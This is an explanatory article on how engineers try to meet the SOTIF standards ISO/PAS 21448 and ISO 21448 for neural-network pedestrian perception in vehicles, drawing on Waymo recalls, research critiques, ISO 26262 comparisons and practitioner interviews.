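# How engineers try to meet SOTIF for machine-learned vehicle perception when the standard gives goals but few methods

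## What SOTIF is and what it asks a developer to show

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of road-vehicle safety engineering that deals with harm from systems in which nothing has broken. A driver-assistance or self-driving function can work as built and still cause a crash, because its developers left a situation out of the specification or because its sensors and software cannot cope with what is on the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first international document on the subject, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO/PAS 21448:2019), in 2019 and replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448:2022, in 2022. Both documents concern functions that perceive their surroundings using complex sensors and algorithms. In a modern car, much of that work is done by neural networks, which are learned components whose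 behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

An accident in Texas illustrates such harm. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported it to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April 2026 one of its robotaxis, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), this happened in San Antonio, where floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

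Waymo reported that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, named no broken part and left the field for the cause empty. A worn or loose component in one car is therefore unlikely to be the cause. A programming error remains possible, since every copy of the software would contain it. But the description fits a function that worked as its developers intended and still didn't respond well enough to deep water on a fast road.

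### Functional safety and SOTIF

Car makers had the ISO 26262 series long before they had a standard for SOTIF. It covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, derive safety goals for the vehicle, and then take measures against random hardware failures, such as a flipped memory cell, and systematic failures, such as a bug. ISO (2022) points out in the SOTIF standard that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe.

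SOTIF addresses that assumption. A car with automatic emergency braking may rely on a camera and a neural network to find pedestrians. If the camera cable comes loose and the car fails to brake, the problem falls under ISO 26262. SOTIF covers cases where the camera, cable, chip and code all work, but the network still fails to detect a person in a dark coat against a low sun.

ISO acknowledges that such weaknesses could be considered systematic design faults, but treats them separately because they call for different measures. The braking system shows why this is reasonable. A second chip protects against the failure of the first, but it doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian, because both chips run the same network on the same image.

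### How a pedestrian detector learns and how it errs

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Continental and other firms, describe the usual way to produce such a network, supervised learning. The developer gathers a set of examples (x, u), in which x is an input and u the right answer. For a pedestrian detector, x is a camera image and u is a set of boxes that people have drawn around every pedestrian in it. The network is a function h with adjustable parameters θ, often millions of them. For each training image it produces boxes of its own, and a loss function L turns the distance between these and the human boxes into a number. An optimisation algorithm then changes θ a little so as to lower the average loss over all n examples:

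(1/n) · Σ L(h(x; θ), u)

After many passes through the data the developer freezes the parameters, and the network goes into the car in that state.

Delseny and colleagues explain that three kinds of error are built into this procedure. Approximation error occurs when the family of functions from which the algorithm chooses contains none that matches the true relation between image and pedestrian. Estimation error, or generalisation error, occurs because the training set is only a sample of what a camera can record, so the best function for the sample differs from the best function for the road. Optimisation error occurs when the algorithm settles in a local minimum and misses the best function for the sample. An engineer cannot find these errors by reading the code line by line, because none of them is a bug.

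To test the network, developers hold back some of the labelled images as test images and run the finished network on them. They usually hold back another part, which machine-learning engineers call the validation set, for choosing settings during training. This is unrelated to validation in the SOTIF sense. On the test images, a false negative is a pedestrian for whom the network produces no sufficiently overlapping box, and a false positive is a box where there is no pedestrian. If the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the network finds 960, its false negative rate is 4 percent.

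The network gives each box a confidence score, and the developer sets the score above which a box counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Both are dangerous in emergency braking, because the car may hit someone it failed to detect, or brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there while a truck is close behind.

A miss in one image may not matter, because the camera delivers many images a second. But misses cluster, because the sun that hides a person in one image also hides that person in the next. If each image had an independent 4 percent chance of a miss, the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row would be about one in a hundred trillion. The real chance is much higher, and a miss rate averaged over a test set does not show the clustering.

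A good test result also holds only for images like those in the test. Distribution shift means that the images a network receives in use come from a different mix of conditions than the images it learned from. Data collected entirely in a Californian summer contain few umbrellas or thick coats and no snow. Test images from the same collection have the same gaps, so the network can score well on them and do badly in a Norwegian winter. Delseny and colleagues see a basic difference from classical software here, because data rather than written instructions determine how a learned component behaves. A developer therefore cannot tell from reading the code what the network will miss.

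### From a weakness to a collision

The central term of the SOTIF documents is functional insufficiency, a weakness that can lead to a hazard without any fault. ISO distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means that the developers described the task incompletely, for example by leaving people in wheelchairs off their list of pedestrians. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, as when a network often misses people in dark clothing in glare.

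An insufficiency has an effect only when a triggering condition, a circumstance in the driving scenario, exposes it. For the pedestrian detector, this might be a low sun straight ahead. ISO's own example is a false detection rather than a missed one. An emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle in front and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is in the braking system's perception.

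In ISO's account, the low sun activates the network's weakness, and the network's output omits a pedestrian (an output insufficiency). If no other part of the system compensates, the vehicle behaves hazardously, in this case by not braking. Harm follows only if the scenario includes someone who could be hurt and nobody gains control in time. A radar that also detects people could prevent the hazardous behaviour. The network's weakness would then be what ISO calls a multiple-point functional insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness elsewhere. In a car with a single camera, the same weakness is a single-point functional insufficiency.

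The driver can also prevent harm or contribute to it. SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate tampering. ISO calls it indirect misuse when, for example, a driver trusts the emergency brake enough to read messages at the wheel. This does not cause the network to miss a person, but the driver will not brake if it does. Direct misuse can itself cause the hazardous behaviour, as when someone switches on a highway function in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign.

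The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of specific conditions for which the developers designed the function. It includes roads, weather and time of day, as well as properties of the vehicle, such as its speed and the range of its sensors. The ODD of the braking system might be paved roads, speeds up to 60 km/h, and daylight or street lighting. Narrowing the ODD makes safety easier to show but also makes the product less useful.

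### How much risk, and what counts as proof

No detector detects every person, so SOTIF requires the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The developer must define "unreasonable" for each function in an acceptance criterion, which can be qualitative or numerical. One of ISO's examples derives a criterion of one accident per X kilometres from traffic statistics. Another compares an unwanted steering intervention with the push of a side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

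A validation target is the amount and kind of testing that a developer must pass to argue that the acceptance criterion holds. ISO gives the example of an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. Suppose the criterion allows one unjustified emergency braking per million kilometres. If such events occur at random at that constant rate, λ, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no worse than λ, this chance must be at most 0.05, so the target is at least about 3/λ, or 3 million kilometres without an event. If one event occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometres.

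The figures are invented, but they illustrate a general difficulty. The test kilometres must resemble the kilometres that customers will drive. Retraining produces a different network, so the developer has to restart the count unless they can argue that the old kilometres still apply.

Both terms apply to the vehicle, whereas a performance target is the measured quality that a component must reach, such as the largest share of pedestrians that the network may miss on test images. It is hard to derive a permitted miss rate from a limit of one accident per X kilometres, because misses come in clusters and not every miss leads to a crash.

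Developers bring these pieces together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For the braking system, the top claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians within its ODD with no unreasonable risk left over. That claim rests on narrower ones, each supported by evidence: the developers have searched for triggering conditions, the network meets its performance target, and the endurance run reached its validation target. ISO describes the 2022 standard as a general argument framework. For the 2019 specification, ISO lets a developer claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that the project has achieved them.

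### Four areas of scenarios

Every driving scenario falls into one of four areas, depending on whether the developer knows about it and whether the function handles it safely.

| Area | Does the developer know the scenario? | Is the behaviour safe? | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | An adult crosses in daylight, and the car has braked in every test |
| 2 | Yes | No | A person in a dark coat crosses against a low sun, and tests have shown misses |
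| 3 | No | No | Someone carries a large mirror across the road; nobody thought of it, and the network would miss the person |
| 4 | No | Yes | Someone crosses on stilts; nobody thought of it, and the network would find the person |

SOTIF work means moving scenarios towards Area 1. When analysis or a test drive reveals the person with the mirror, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. A better network or a second sensor then moves it to Area 1. Scenarios can also move the other way, because retraining on new images can make the network miss pedestrians that the earlier version detected.

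Some unsafe scenarios remain in Areas 2 and 3 at release, and the developer has to show that both areas are small enough. Engineers can test each scenario in Area 2 because those scenarios are already listed. Nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, so the developer can only estimate how often the vehicle would encounter them. Learned components make this estimate harder because their weak spots may not be where a person would look.

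### The process step by step

ISO lays out the work in clauses 5 to 13 of the 2022 standard. The order is logical more than chronological, since the developer repeatedly has to return to earlier steps while working through later ones.

The developer first specifies the function and its design. For the braking system, this means the ODD, the speeds, the camera and its field of view, how a detected pedestrian leads to a brake command, the known weaknesses, and what the design does about them.

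The developer next identifies hazards at the vehicle level. Two obvious ones are that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian and that it brakes when no pedestrian is there. They judge the severity of each, ask whether the people involved could still prevent harm, and set the acceptance criteria.

The third step is to search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Engineers go through sensors, algorithms and actuators, and through foreseeable misuse, and ask what could go wrong under which circumstances. It helps to separate the three stages of what ISO calls the sense-plan-act model. In San Antonio the Waymo car sensed the water but planned the wrong response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo in July, concerns cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo gave two possible reasons, a wrong priority among hazards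 (planning) and a failure to recognise the zone (sensing). An engineer working on a pedestrian detector is mostly concerned with sensing, and asks about glare, rain on the lens, crowds, children and people half hidden behind parked cars. The developer then estimates whether the system's response to each potential triggering condition is acceptable.

If the risk is not acceptable, the developer modifies the function. The developer can change the system by adding training data, a radar, or a run-time monitor, which is software that checks during driving whether the network's output can be trusted. The developer can also restrict the function, for example by switching it off above a certain speed, or can hand control to the driver or make misuse harder. Every modification changes the specification, so the developer repeats the analysis from the revised specification.

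After planning the tests, the developer begins verification, which mainly concerns Area 2. Engineers test the known scenarios, first for sensing, planning and actuation separately and then for the whole system. For the braking system, they would stage the dark coat and the low sun on a test track, replay recorded images, or simulate the scene. Validation follows and mainly concerns Area 3. The developer looks for scenarios nobody has thought of, using long drives in ordinary traffic and large simulations, and compares the results with the validation targets.

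Before release, someone has to review all the evidence and recommend for or against releasing the function. The process ended there in the 2019 specification. In 2022, ISO added a final step, field observation, in which the manufacturer collects, evaluates and resolves reports of hazardous behaviour after the function has reached customers.

Waymo's flood recall shows how this last step can work and how hard it is to finish. On the day of the accident, the company used weather-related controls and map changes as an interim measure to narrow what it calls the approved scope of operation, in effect the ODD. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), described the final remedy as still under development.

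On 20 May a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before the company's triggers could take effect. A passenger gave a more troubling account in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), saying her taxi drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The restriction kept cars away from places where Waymo expected floods, so it could do little for a car that met flooding nobody had predicted.

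In November, several Waymo cars stalled on San Francisco streets during heavy rain, and the company suspended service there before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles that month after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

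### From the 2019 specification to the 2022 standard

PAS in ISO/PAS 21448:2019 stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document ISO uses when a market needs something quickly. The experts of a working group agree on a text and their committee approves it, without the full rounds of national comment and voting that an International Standard goes through. Users can apply it at once, and their experience feeds into a later standard. Within six years, ISO must turn a PAS into another type of document or withdraw it. Although these specifications are called publicly available, ISO charges for them, as it does for its standards. On the copyright page of the 2019 specification, it forbids copying the text or posting it on the internet without written permission.

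The specification appeared in January 2019 and the standard in June 2022. The largest change concerns the levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no such person within a limited operational design domain (ODD), and at Level 5 the ODD is unlimited.

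ISO's 2019 scope clause covered emergency intervention systems and driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider using the document for higher levels, but additional measures might be necessary. The 2022 scope clause covers emergency intervention systems and Levels 1 to 5, so it includes robotaxis such as Waymo's, which drive without anyone at the wheel. It also covers remote operators and back offices where their part in the driving can lead to hazards.

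ISO also changed its vocabulary between 2019 and 2022. "Triggering event" became "triggering condition", which allows for several circumstances that build up gradually, and "performance limitation" became "performance insufficiency". The 2019 definition of SOTIF included foreseeable misuse alongside functional insufficiencies. The 2022 definition mentions only functional insufficiencies, and the standard covers misuse through the system's inability to prevent it or to detect and mitigate it.

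The introduction to the first version of ISO 21448, published in 2019, included functions that use machine learning among those that may fail to comprehend a situation. By 2022, the table that matches causes of hazards to standards had a separate row for the functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence, which it assigned to ISO 21448. ISO later published a separate document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

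## Why the specification sets goals and leaves methods open

Engineers who work on neural networks for cars soon criticized the 2019 specification. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, of Volkswagen and the parts supplier Valeo, called ISO's treatment of machine learning "very general" and found it lacking in technical depth and practical use. They also objected that ISO considered machine learning only up to Level 2, where a driver watches the road and can catch the network's mistakes. They wanted new standards or extensions of the existing ones.

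Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues at exida, a functional-safety firm, came to a similar view in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019). They regard the SOTIF specification, ISO 26262 and the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 as essential to a safe automated vehicle, but they write that none of the three presents solutions for making a system with learned components safe.

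Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), from the chip maker NVIDIA and Texas A&M University, made a more technical version of the complaint in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*. They write that ISO treats the network as a black box, judged only by its inputs and outputs, and suggests that developers improve its performance and robustness. Robustness is how well the network copes with disturbed images, for example when rain covers the lens. The researchers argue that improving these qualities is the difficult part.

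Before the SOTIF specification was published, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) compared a draft of it with Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development. The draft addressed performance limitations in the hazard analysis and the safety concept, mostly by suggesting classes of limitations that engineers could use as triggers in scenarios. It also named techniques for testing whole vehicles. But it had no counterpart to Part 6, so it set no requirements for developing the software itself.

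### What the two documents provide

Some of the criticism goes too far. The focus on Levels 1 and 2 applied to the whole 2019 specification, not just to machine learning, and it was not a strict limit. ISO also named machine learning in the introduction and devoted an annex to off-line training, which ends before the network goes into the car. Radlak and colleagues nevertheless write that the specification does not cover the application of machine learning.

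According to the specification's table of contents, the numbered clauses take up about the first 29 pages, and seven annexes fill most of the rest.

| Annex of the 2019 specification | Subject | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| A | Examples of SOTIF activities | 3 pages |
| B | An acceptable false alarm rate for emergency braking | 8 pages |
| C | Validation of systems to which SOTIF applies | 2 pages |
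| D | Verification and validation of perception systems | 3 pages |
| E | A method for deriving misuse scenarios | 3 pages |
| F | An example of building scenarios for safety analysis | 3 pages |
| G | Implications for off-line training | 2 pages |

The clause on triggering events is about two pages long. It covers algorithms, sensors and actuators, and whether the system's response is acceptable. In the introduction, ISO lists several kinds of evidence: technical reviews, test cases with high coverage of relevant scenarios, deliberate injection of triggering events, long drives, simulation, and in-the-loop testing, in which engineers run the real software or hardware against a simulated vehicle and road.

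A team could use all of these on a pedestrian detector, but ISO does not require it to. Only the eight subclauses that state objectives are normative, meaning that a developer who claims compliance must meet them. Everything else, including the annexes, is informative. A developer may ignore the annex on perception testing and still comply, provided it has a sound argument that it meets the objectives.

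ISO reworked and expanded the clauses and annexes in the 2022 standard, giving it more structure. Clauses 5 to 13 now each have a subclause on work products, the documents a project produces as evidence. Four broader annexes replaced the earlier seven. They cover general guidance, the analysis of scenarios and systems, verification and validation, and specific aspects such as communication between a vehicle and its surroundings. The clause on functional insufficiencies has separate headings for planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and misuse, but none specifically for perception algorithms such as pedestrian detectors.

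The complaint that the standard gives few methods is therefore only partly true. ISO specifies which activities to carry out and which kinds of evidence could support them, but developers choose the techniques for a learned component and decide when the results are good enough.

### Finding the triggering conditions for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a team has to identify the triggering conditions for an emergency braking system with one camera and one neural network. It first has to decide what counts as a pedestrian. Someone pushing a bicycle probably does. A child on a scooter, a worker waist-deep in a manhole and a mannequin on the pavement are harder cases. These decisions determine what the team later counts as a miss or a false alarm.

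The team then chooses which circumstances to examine. Low sun, darkness and rain are obvious. Sämann and colleagues add changes that a safety engineer might overlook, such as unfamiliar car brands, decorations on walls, a different camera lens, a slightly different mounting position, and insects smashed on the lens. Radlak and colleagues cite a project that had identified 1,470 hazards for computer vision algorithms. Circumstances also combine, so a scene described by ten properties with five possible values each has 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million.

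The team then needs a rule for when a circumstance counts as a triggering condition. A bug in ordinary code often appears every time the same input occurs, but a network's weakness usually appears as a higher error rate in certain conditions. If the detector misses 4 percent of pedestrians overall and 6 percent against a low sun, the team has to decide whether that difference is large enough to make low sun a triggering condition. It must also decide whether to count misses in single images or only runs of misses long enough to delay braking.

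The team also has to decide how much evidence to collect. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate in one combination of circumstances is below 1 percent, it has to detect about 300 independent pedestrians without a miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Doing this for every combination would take almost 3 billion pedestrians. No team will collect that many, so the team has to leave out most combinations and argue that the tested ones represent the rest. It must also decide how far to trust staged scenes and computer-generated images.

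If a detector misses many people in images with low sun, the cause may be something else in those images, such as dark winter coats. Sämann and colleagues recommend heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. An expert might see from them that the detector relies on only part of the body, and could then predict that it will miss people when a parked car hides that part. Mohseni and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody has shown that such explanations are complete, and developers mainly use them to improve networks, not to support a safety assessment.

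Last, the team must decide when to stop looking for conditions, because the objective is the same whether they examine a hundred or ten thousand.

### Why ISO may have left the methods open

Part of the explanation is in ISO's own text, and part is inference.

The standard's narrow early scope is documented, and detailed rules for the network may have seemed less urgent while a driver supervised the car. This is a weak explanation for emergency braking, which acts when the driver has already failed to react. It also doesn't explain why ISO still described the 2022 standard as a general argument framework after extending the scope to Level 5.

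ISO may have left methods open because SOTIF is not tied to any one technology, though this too is an inference. The same clauses have to cover radar, maps, hand-written tracking code and neural networks, and instructions for labelling camera images would be irrelevant to much of that. But in the introduction to the 2022 standard, ISO singled out machine learning as particularly affected by the problems SOTIF addresses, so neutrality alone would not have ruled out a part devoted to machine learning.

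The best-supported reason is the lack of agreed methods. Both documents exclude functions of existing systems, such as airbags and dynamic stability control, for which engineers already have well-established and well-trusted measures for design, verification and validation. Most of the remaining functions have no trusted method that ISO could have specified.

Research from those years also describes a lack of settled methods. Salay and Czarnecki found that most good practices in machine-learning engineering lacked consensus and had not been documented. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, was one candidate method, but Sämann and colleagues noted that it did not scale to the networks then in use. Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, reported "minimal guidance" for developing learned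 components under a standard such as ISO 26262, and surveyed the research literature for techniques that might help.

Agreeing on a standard also takes time. Radlak and colleagues argue against a separate standard for machine learning partly because the whole community of safety experts would have to review and negotiate it carefully. A new standard might also duplicate or contradict the existing ones.

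### Why "pedestrian" has no complete specification

Better techniques would not remove every obstacle. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, take up an argument that Spanfelner and colleagues made in 2012. Software development in ISO 26262 follows a V-shaped model, in which engineers go down the left side by refining each requirement into a more detailed specification, then up the right side by testing the software at each level. This assumes that they can specify every component's behaviour completely. Salay and colleagues suspect that a complete specification is impossible in principle for pedestrian recognition.

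Salay and Czarnecki make the point formally. Let F be a function that takes an image I and answers yes or no to the question of whether it shows a pedestrian. A sufficient condition S and a necessary condition N then satisfy:

- if S(I) holds, then F(I) = yes
- if F(I) = yes, then N(I) holds

Their sufficient condition describes a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. Almost anything that fits the description is a pedestrian, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and a person whose head is behind a sign. Their necessary condition, a height below 8 feet, excludes lamp posts but admits dogs and bins. Nobody has a condition that is both sufficient and necessary, which an engineer would need to specify the task completely.

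Adding more rules leads to what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms, torsos and heads, but a program that receives only pixels also needs definitions of those parts, which are no easier to define than a pedestrian.

People learn such categories partly from examples, and developers train networks for the same reason. But a training set cannot replace the missing specification, because it gives the right answer only for the labelled images in it. A specification such as "every object taller than 8 feet is not a pedestrian" applies to infinitely many images, including ones nobody has taken.

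Engineers can still write partial specifications. Besides necessary and sufficient conditions, Salay and Czarnecki propose invariants, which are changes to an image that should not change the output. If F is the perception function and g is such a change, then F(g(I)) should equal F(I) for every image I. For example, g might move the scene one pixel to the right or add snow. A team can use an invariant to create new test images or to train the model. It can also check the height limit for pedestrians while the car is driving and reject a "pedestrian" as tall as a house.

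Sometimes the team can avoid a difficult concept such as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precise enough for ordinary programming with suitable sensors, and a car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian. They propose using machine learning for a safety requirement only if programmed software cannot meet it acceptably. The drawback of the stricter requirement is that a car that treats everything as an obstacle cannot allow for people being less predictable than objects such as bins.

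#### The semantic gap

Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a function to do and what its specification states. Suppose a specification requires a network to detect 99 percent of pedestrians taller than 80 centimetres. A crouching toddler is shorter than that, so the network could miss every crouching toddler and still meet the requirement, even though everyone on the project would agree that the car must not hit them.

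The vocabulary of the 2019 ISO specification made it hard to describe gaps in a system's own specification. ISO defined intended functionality as the "behaviour specified for a system", which, read literally, makes any unspecified behaviour unintended. The 2022 category of insufficiency of specification gives engineers a name for an omission, such as a specification that leaves out toddlers, but does not help them find it before an accident.

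A second mismatch arises during training. Mohseni and colleagues warn that what the model learned may differ from the designer's objectives. A detector might find people in the test images because they stand on pavements, and then miss someone who has got out of a broken-down car on a motorway. A complete specification would not prevent this, because training adjusts the network to fit labelled examples, not the specification's wording. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore require developers to examine why a network passed or failed a test, which they can do only if they can interpret the network.

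### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

In contrast to the SOTIF standard, Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists techniques and grades them by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a risk class from A (lowest) to D (highest). For handling software errors, for example, it highly recommends graceful degradation (keeping the most important functions running when something fails) at ASIL C and D. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

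Salay and colleagues counted 75 such techniques in Part 6. They examined the 34 that apply to individual software units, assuming that learned components would appear only at that level and that programmers would write the architecture connecting them. They sorted these techniques into three groups:

- **Directly applicable.** Engineers can test boundary values without knowing how the component works inside. They can also inject faults, in a network's case by breaking connections or changing weights at random.
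- **Applicable after adaptation.** In a walk-through, reviewers read an implementation step by step, and nobody can read millions of parameters that way.
- **Not applicable.** The rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a trained network.

About 40 percent of the 34 techniques do not apply, and about 60 percent apply directly or with changes. Later papers report this result differently. Mohseni and colleagues write that about 40 percent of software safety methods do not apply, but the original figure covers only unit-level techniques. Radlak and colleagues write that developers can apply or adapt 70 percent of the unit-level techniques that ISO highly recommends.

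The 2017 text contains no figure of 70 percent. Averaged over the four ASILs, the share of highly recommended techniques that do not apply is also about 40 percent. The share varies widely between levels, so 70 percent could describe one of them. It could also come from the 2018 version of *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki published through SAE International. Until someone traces the figure, it is safer to cite "about 40 percent of unit-level techniques do not apply".

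The percentage is a poor measure of how much safety is lost. Ten of the 34 techniques are design rules for source code, such as avoiding recursion and limiting the use of pointers, and Salay and Czarnecki found that these suit learned components poorly. Losing these rules matters less than losing a specification to test against. A technique may also apply without being very useful, and Radlak and colleagues point out that the analysis did not examine how well the techniques that still apply handle the new kinds of failure.

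*Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) reports that ISO highly recommends 27 of the 34 techniques at ASIL D, the highest risk class, and that seven of these need adaptation, including inspection and branch coverage. Branch coverage measures how many of a program's decision paths the tests have exercised. After interviewing two safety experts, Henriksson and colleagues concluded that branch coverage matters less for a neural network than sensitivity, which is how much a small disturbance of the input changes the output.

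In their 2018 report Salay and Czarnecki went further and estimated how much the missing specification and the unreadable network each cost. For every ASIL a they calculated a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over the methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, so the score is a weighted share of usable methods. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

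| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Testing remains almost fully usable if a component has a specification, because testers do not need to look inside it. Verification loses the most when people cannot interpret the component. A pedestrian detector lacks a specification and people cannot interpret it, a combination that Salay and Czarnecki did not score. It is unlikely to do better than the lower of their two scores for each activity, which would leave about a quarter of verification and half of testing usable. Partial specifications would recover some of the loss.

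### Should a standard prescribe methods?

A prescriptive standard specifies what developers should do, whereas a goal-based standard specifies what they should achieve and calls for an argument that they have achieved it. Most standards combine the two. Part 6 of ISO 26262 leans towards prescription because it names techniques, while the 2019 SOTIF specification is goal-based.

Radlak and colleagues are among the critics, but they provide a good defence of open methods. ISO 26262 also leaves much open. It does not specify how to build a safe processor or safe permanent storage, and it refers to the fault injection test without defining it in detail. Car makers and suppliers have still used the standard since 2011. Engineers can put good practice for machine learning into separate documents, as they have done for other technologies.

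Part 6 of ISO 26262 supports this defence. ISO wrote its techniques with languages such as C in mind, and many of them make no sense for trained components. Salay and colleagues, who documented this gap, note that the same bias makes it hard to accept even mature alternatives such as functional programming. They recommended moving towards goals by stating the intent of each technique. For example, instead of banning the reuse of variable names, ISO could require accepted techniques for making an implementation clearer. That requirement would still apply after a change of technology.

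A standard that prescribes methods can also exclude a technology. Radlak and colleagues report that IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, explicitly recommends against artificial intelligence. That recommendation does not help a developer who needs a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products that grew out of a draft by Koopman and colleagues, is goal-based but still detailed. Radlak and colleagues, who updated their 2019 paper after the standard came out in April 2020, explain that it lists the topics a developer must address in a safety case. It recommends no particular technology and sets no pass or fail criteria for performance. The list makes it harder to overlook a topic, and an assessor can go through it item by item, but the developer still has to find a technique for each topic. Sämann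 and colleagues found many useful guidelines in the draft but no concise overview of what causes the weaknesses of neural networks.

This defence answers only part of the complaint. ISO can mention fault injection without defining it because engineers have done it for decades and assessors know roughly what a competent test looks like. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki found no comparable body of accepted practice for finding a network's triggering conditions. Leaving the method open works well when the profession has such practice to draw on, but otherwise each project has to invent its own method and then persuade an assessor who has little to compare it with.

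A durable goal also doesn't specify how many errors are too many. Salay and Czarnecki explain that under ISO 26262 every failure of a software unit in testing is serious and needs careful assessment, since programmers can in principle remove every error they know about. For hardware, a very low failure rate is acceptable because random failures are unavoidable. A neural network is software, but it almost always fails on some test images, so developers need a permitted error rate for it, as they do for hardware. One supplier might settle on a miss rate of 1 percent and another on 4 percent. Both could write a safety case, and the car maker could not determine from the objectives alone whether either rate was low enough.

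## What practitioners report about applying safety standards to perception

Much of the criticism of the SOTIF standards comes from researchers who compared their wording with the properties of neural networks. Interviews with engineers are a better guide to whether the problems these researchers describe delay real projects. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies that work on perception for driver assistance and automated driving.

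The researchers held seven interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, each lasting one and a half to two hours. They recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts. The participants included product owners, machine-learning engineers, testers, data scientists, a compliance officer and a system safety engineer. At least three researchers helped label the topics in each transcript, and few new topics appeared after the fifth interview.

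The interviews concerned requirements engineering, the work of deciding and writing down what a system must do. SOTIF hardly comes up in the published findings. Participants mentioned PAS-1883, a specification for describing operational design domains (ODDs), and the researchers added ISO 21448 as another standard that includes ODDs. The last interview took place before the 2022 standard came out. The study therefore provides evidence about whether engineers can do the work SOTIF requires, but little evidence of what they think of the standards.

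### Requirements that stop at the network

Breaking requirements down into smaller ones came up in every interview, and 90 percent of participants discussed it. (Such percentages count the people who talked about a topic, not those who found it difficult.) One participant described the usual procedure, in which engineers start from a goal for the whole vehicle, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, then sketch an architecture and divide the goal among its parts. Another rejected this procedure for automated driving because they thought it impossible to capture the vehicle's behaviour in requirements. A third said the classic approach still works for the rest of the system but is hard to follow for the part they called a black box.

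The difficulty is greater for the training data than for the network. One participant could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw boxes when labeling images. The required precision depends on how the software uses the boxes.

An invented example shows why. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². Suppose its camera has a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, and a pedestrian of height H = 1.7 metres stands at distance d = 26 metres. The height of the pedestrian in the image is

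h = f · H / d ≈ 65 pixels

If the software calculates distance from the height of the pedestrian's bounding box, a box that is 3 pixels too short makes the pedestrian appear about 1.2 metres too far away, but the same error hardly matters if the software gets the distance from a radar. An engineer who knows only the braking requirement therefore cannot tell how careful the annotators must be.

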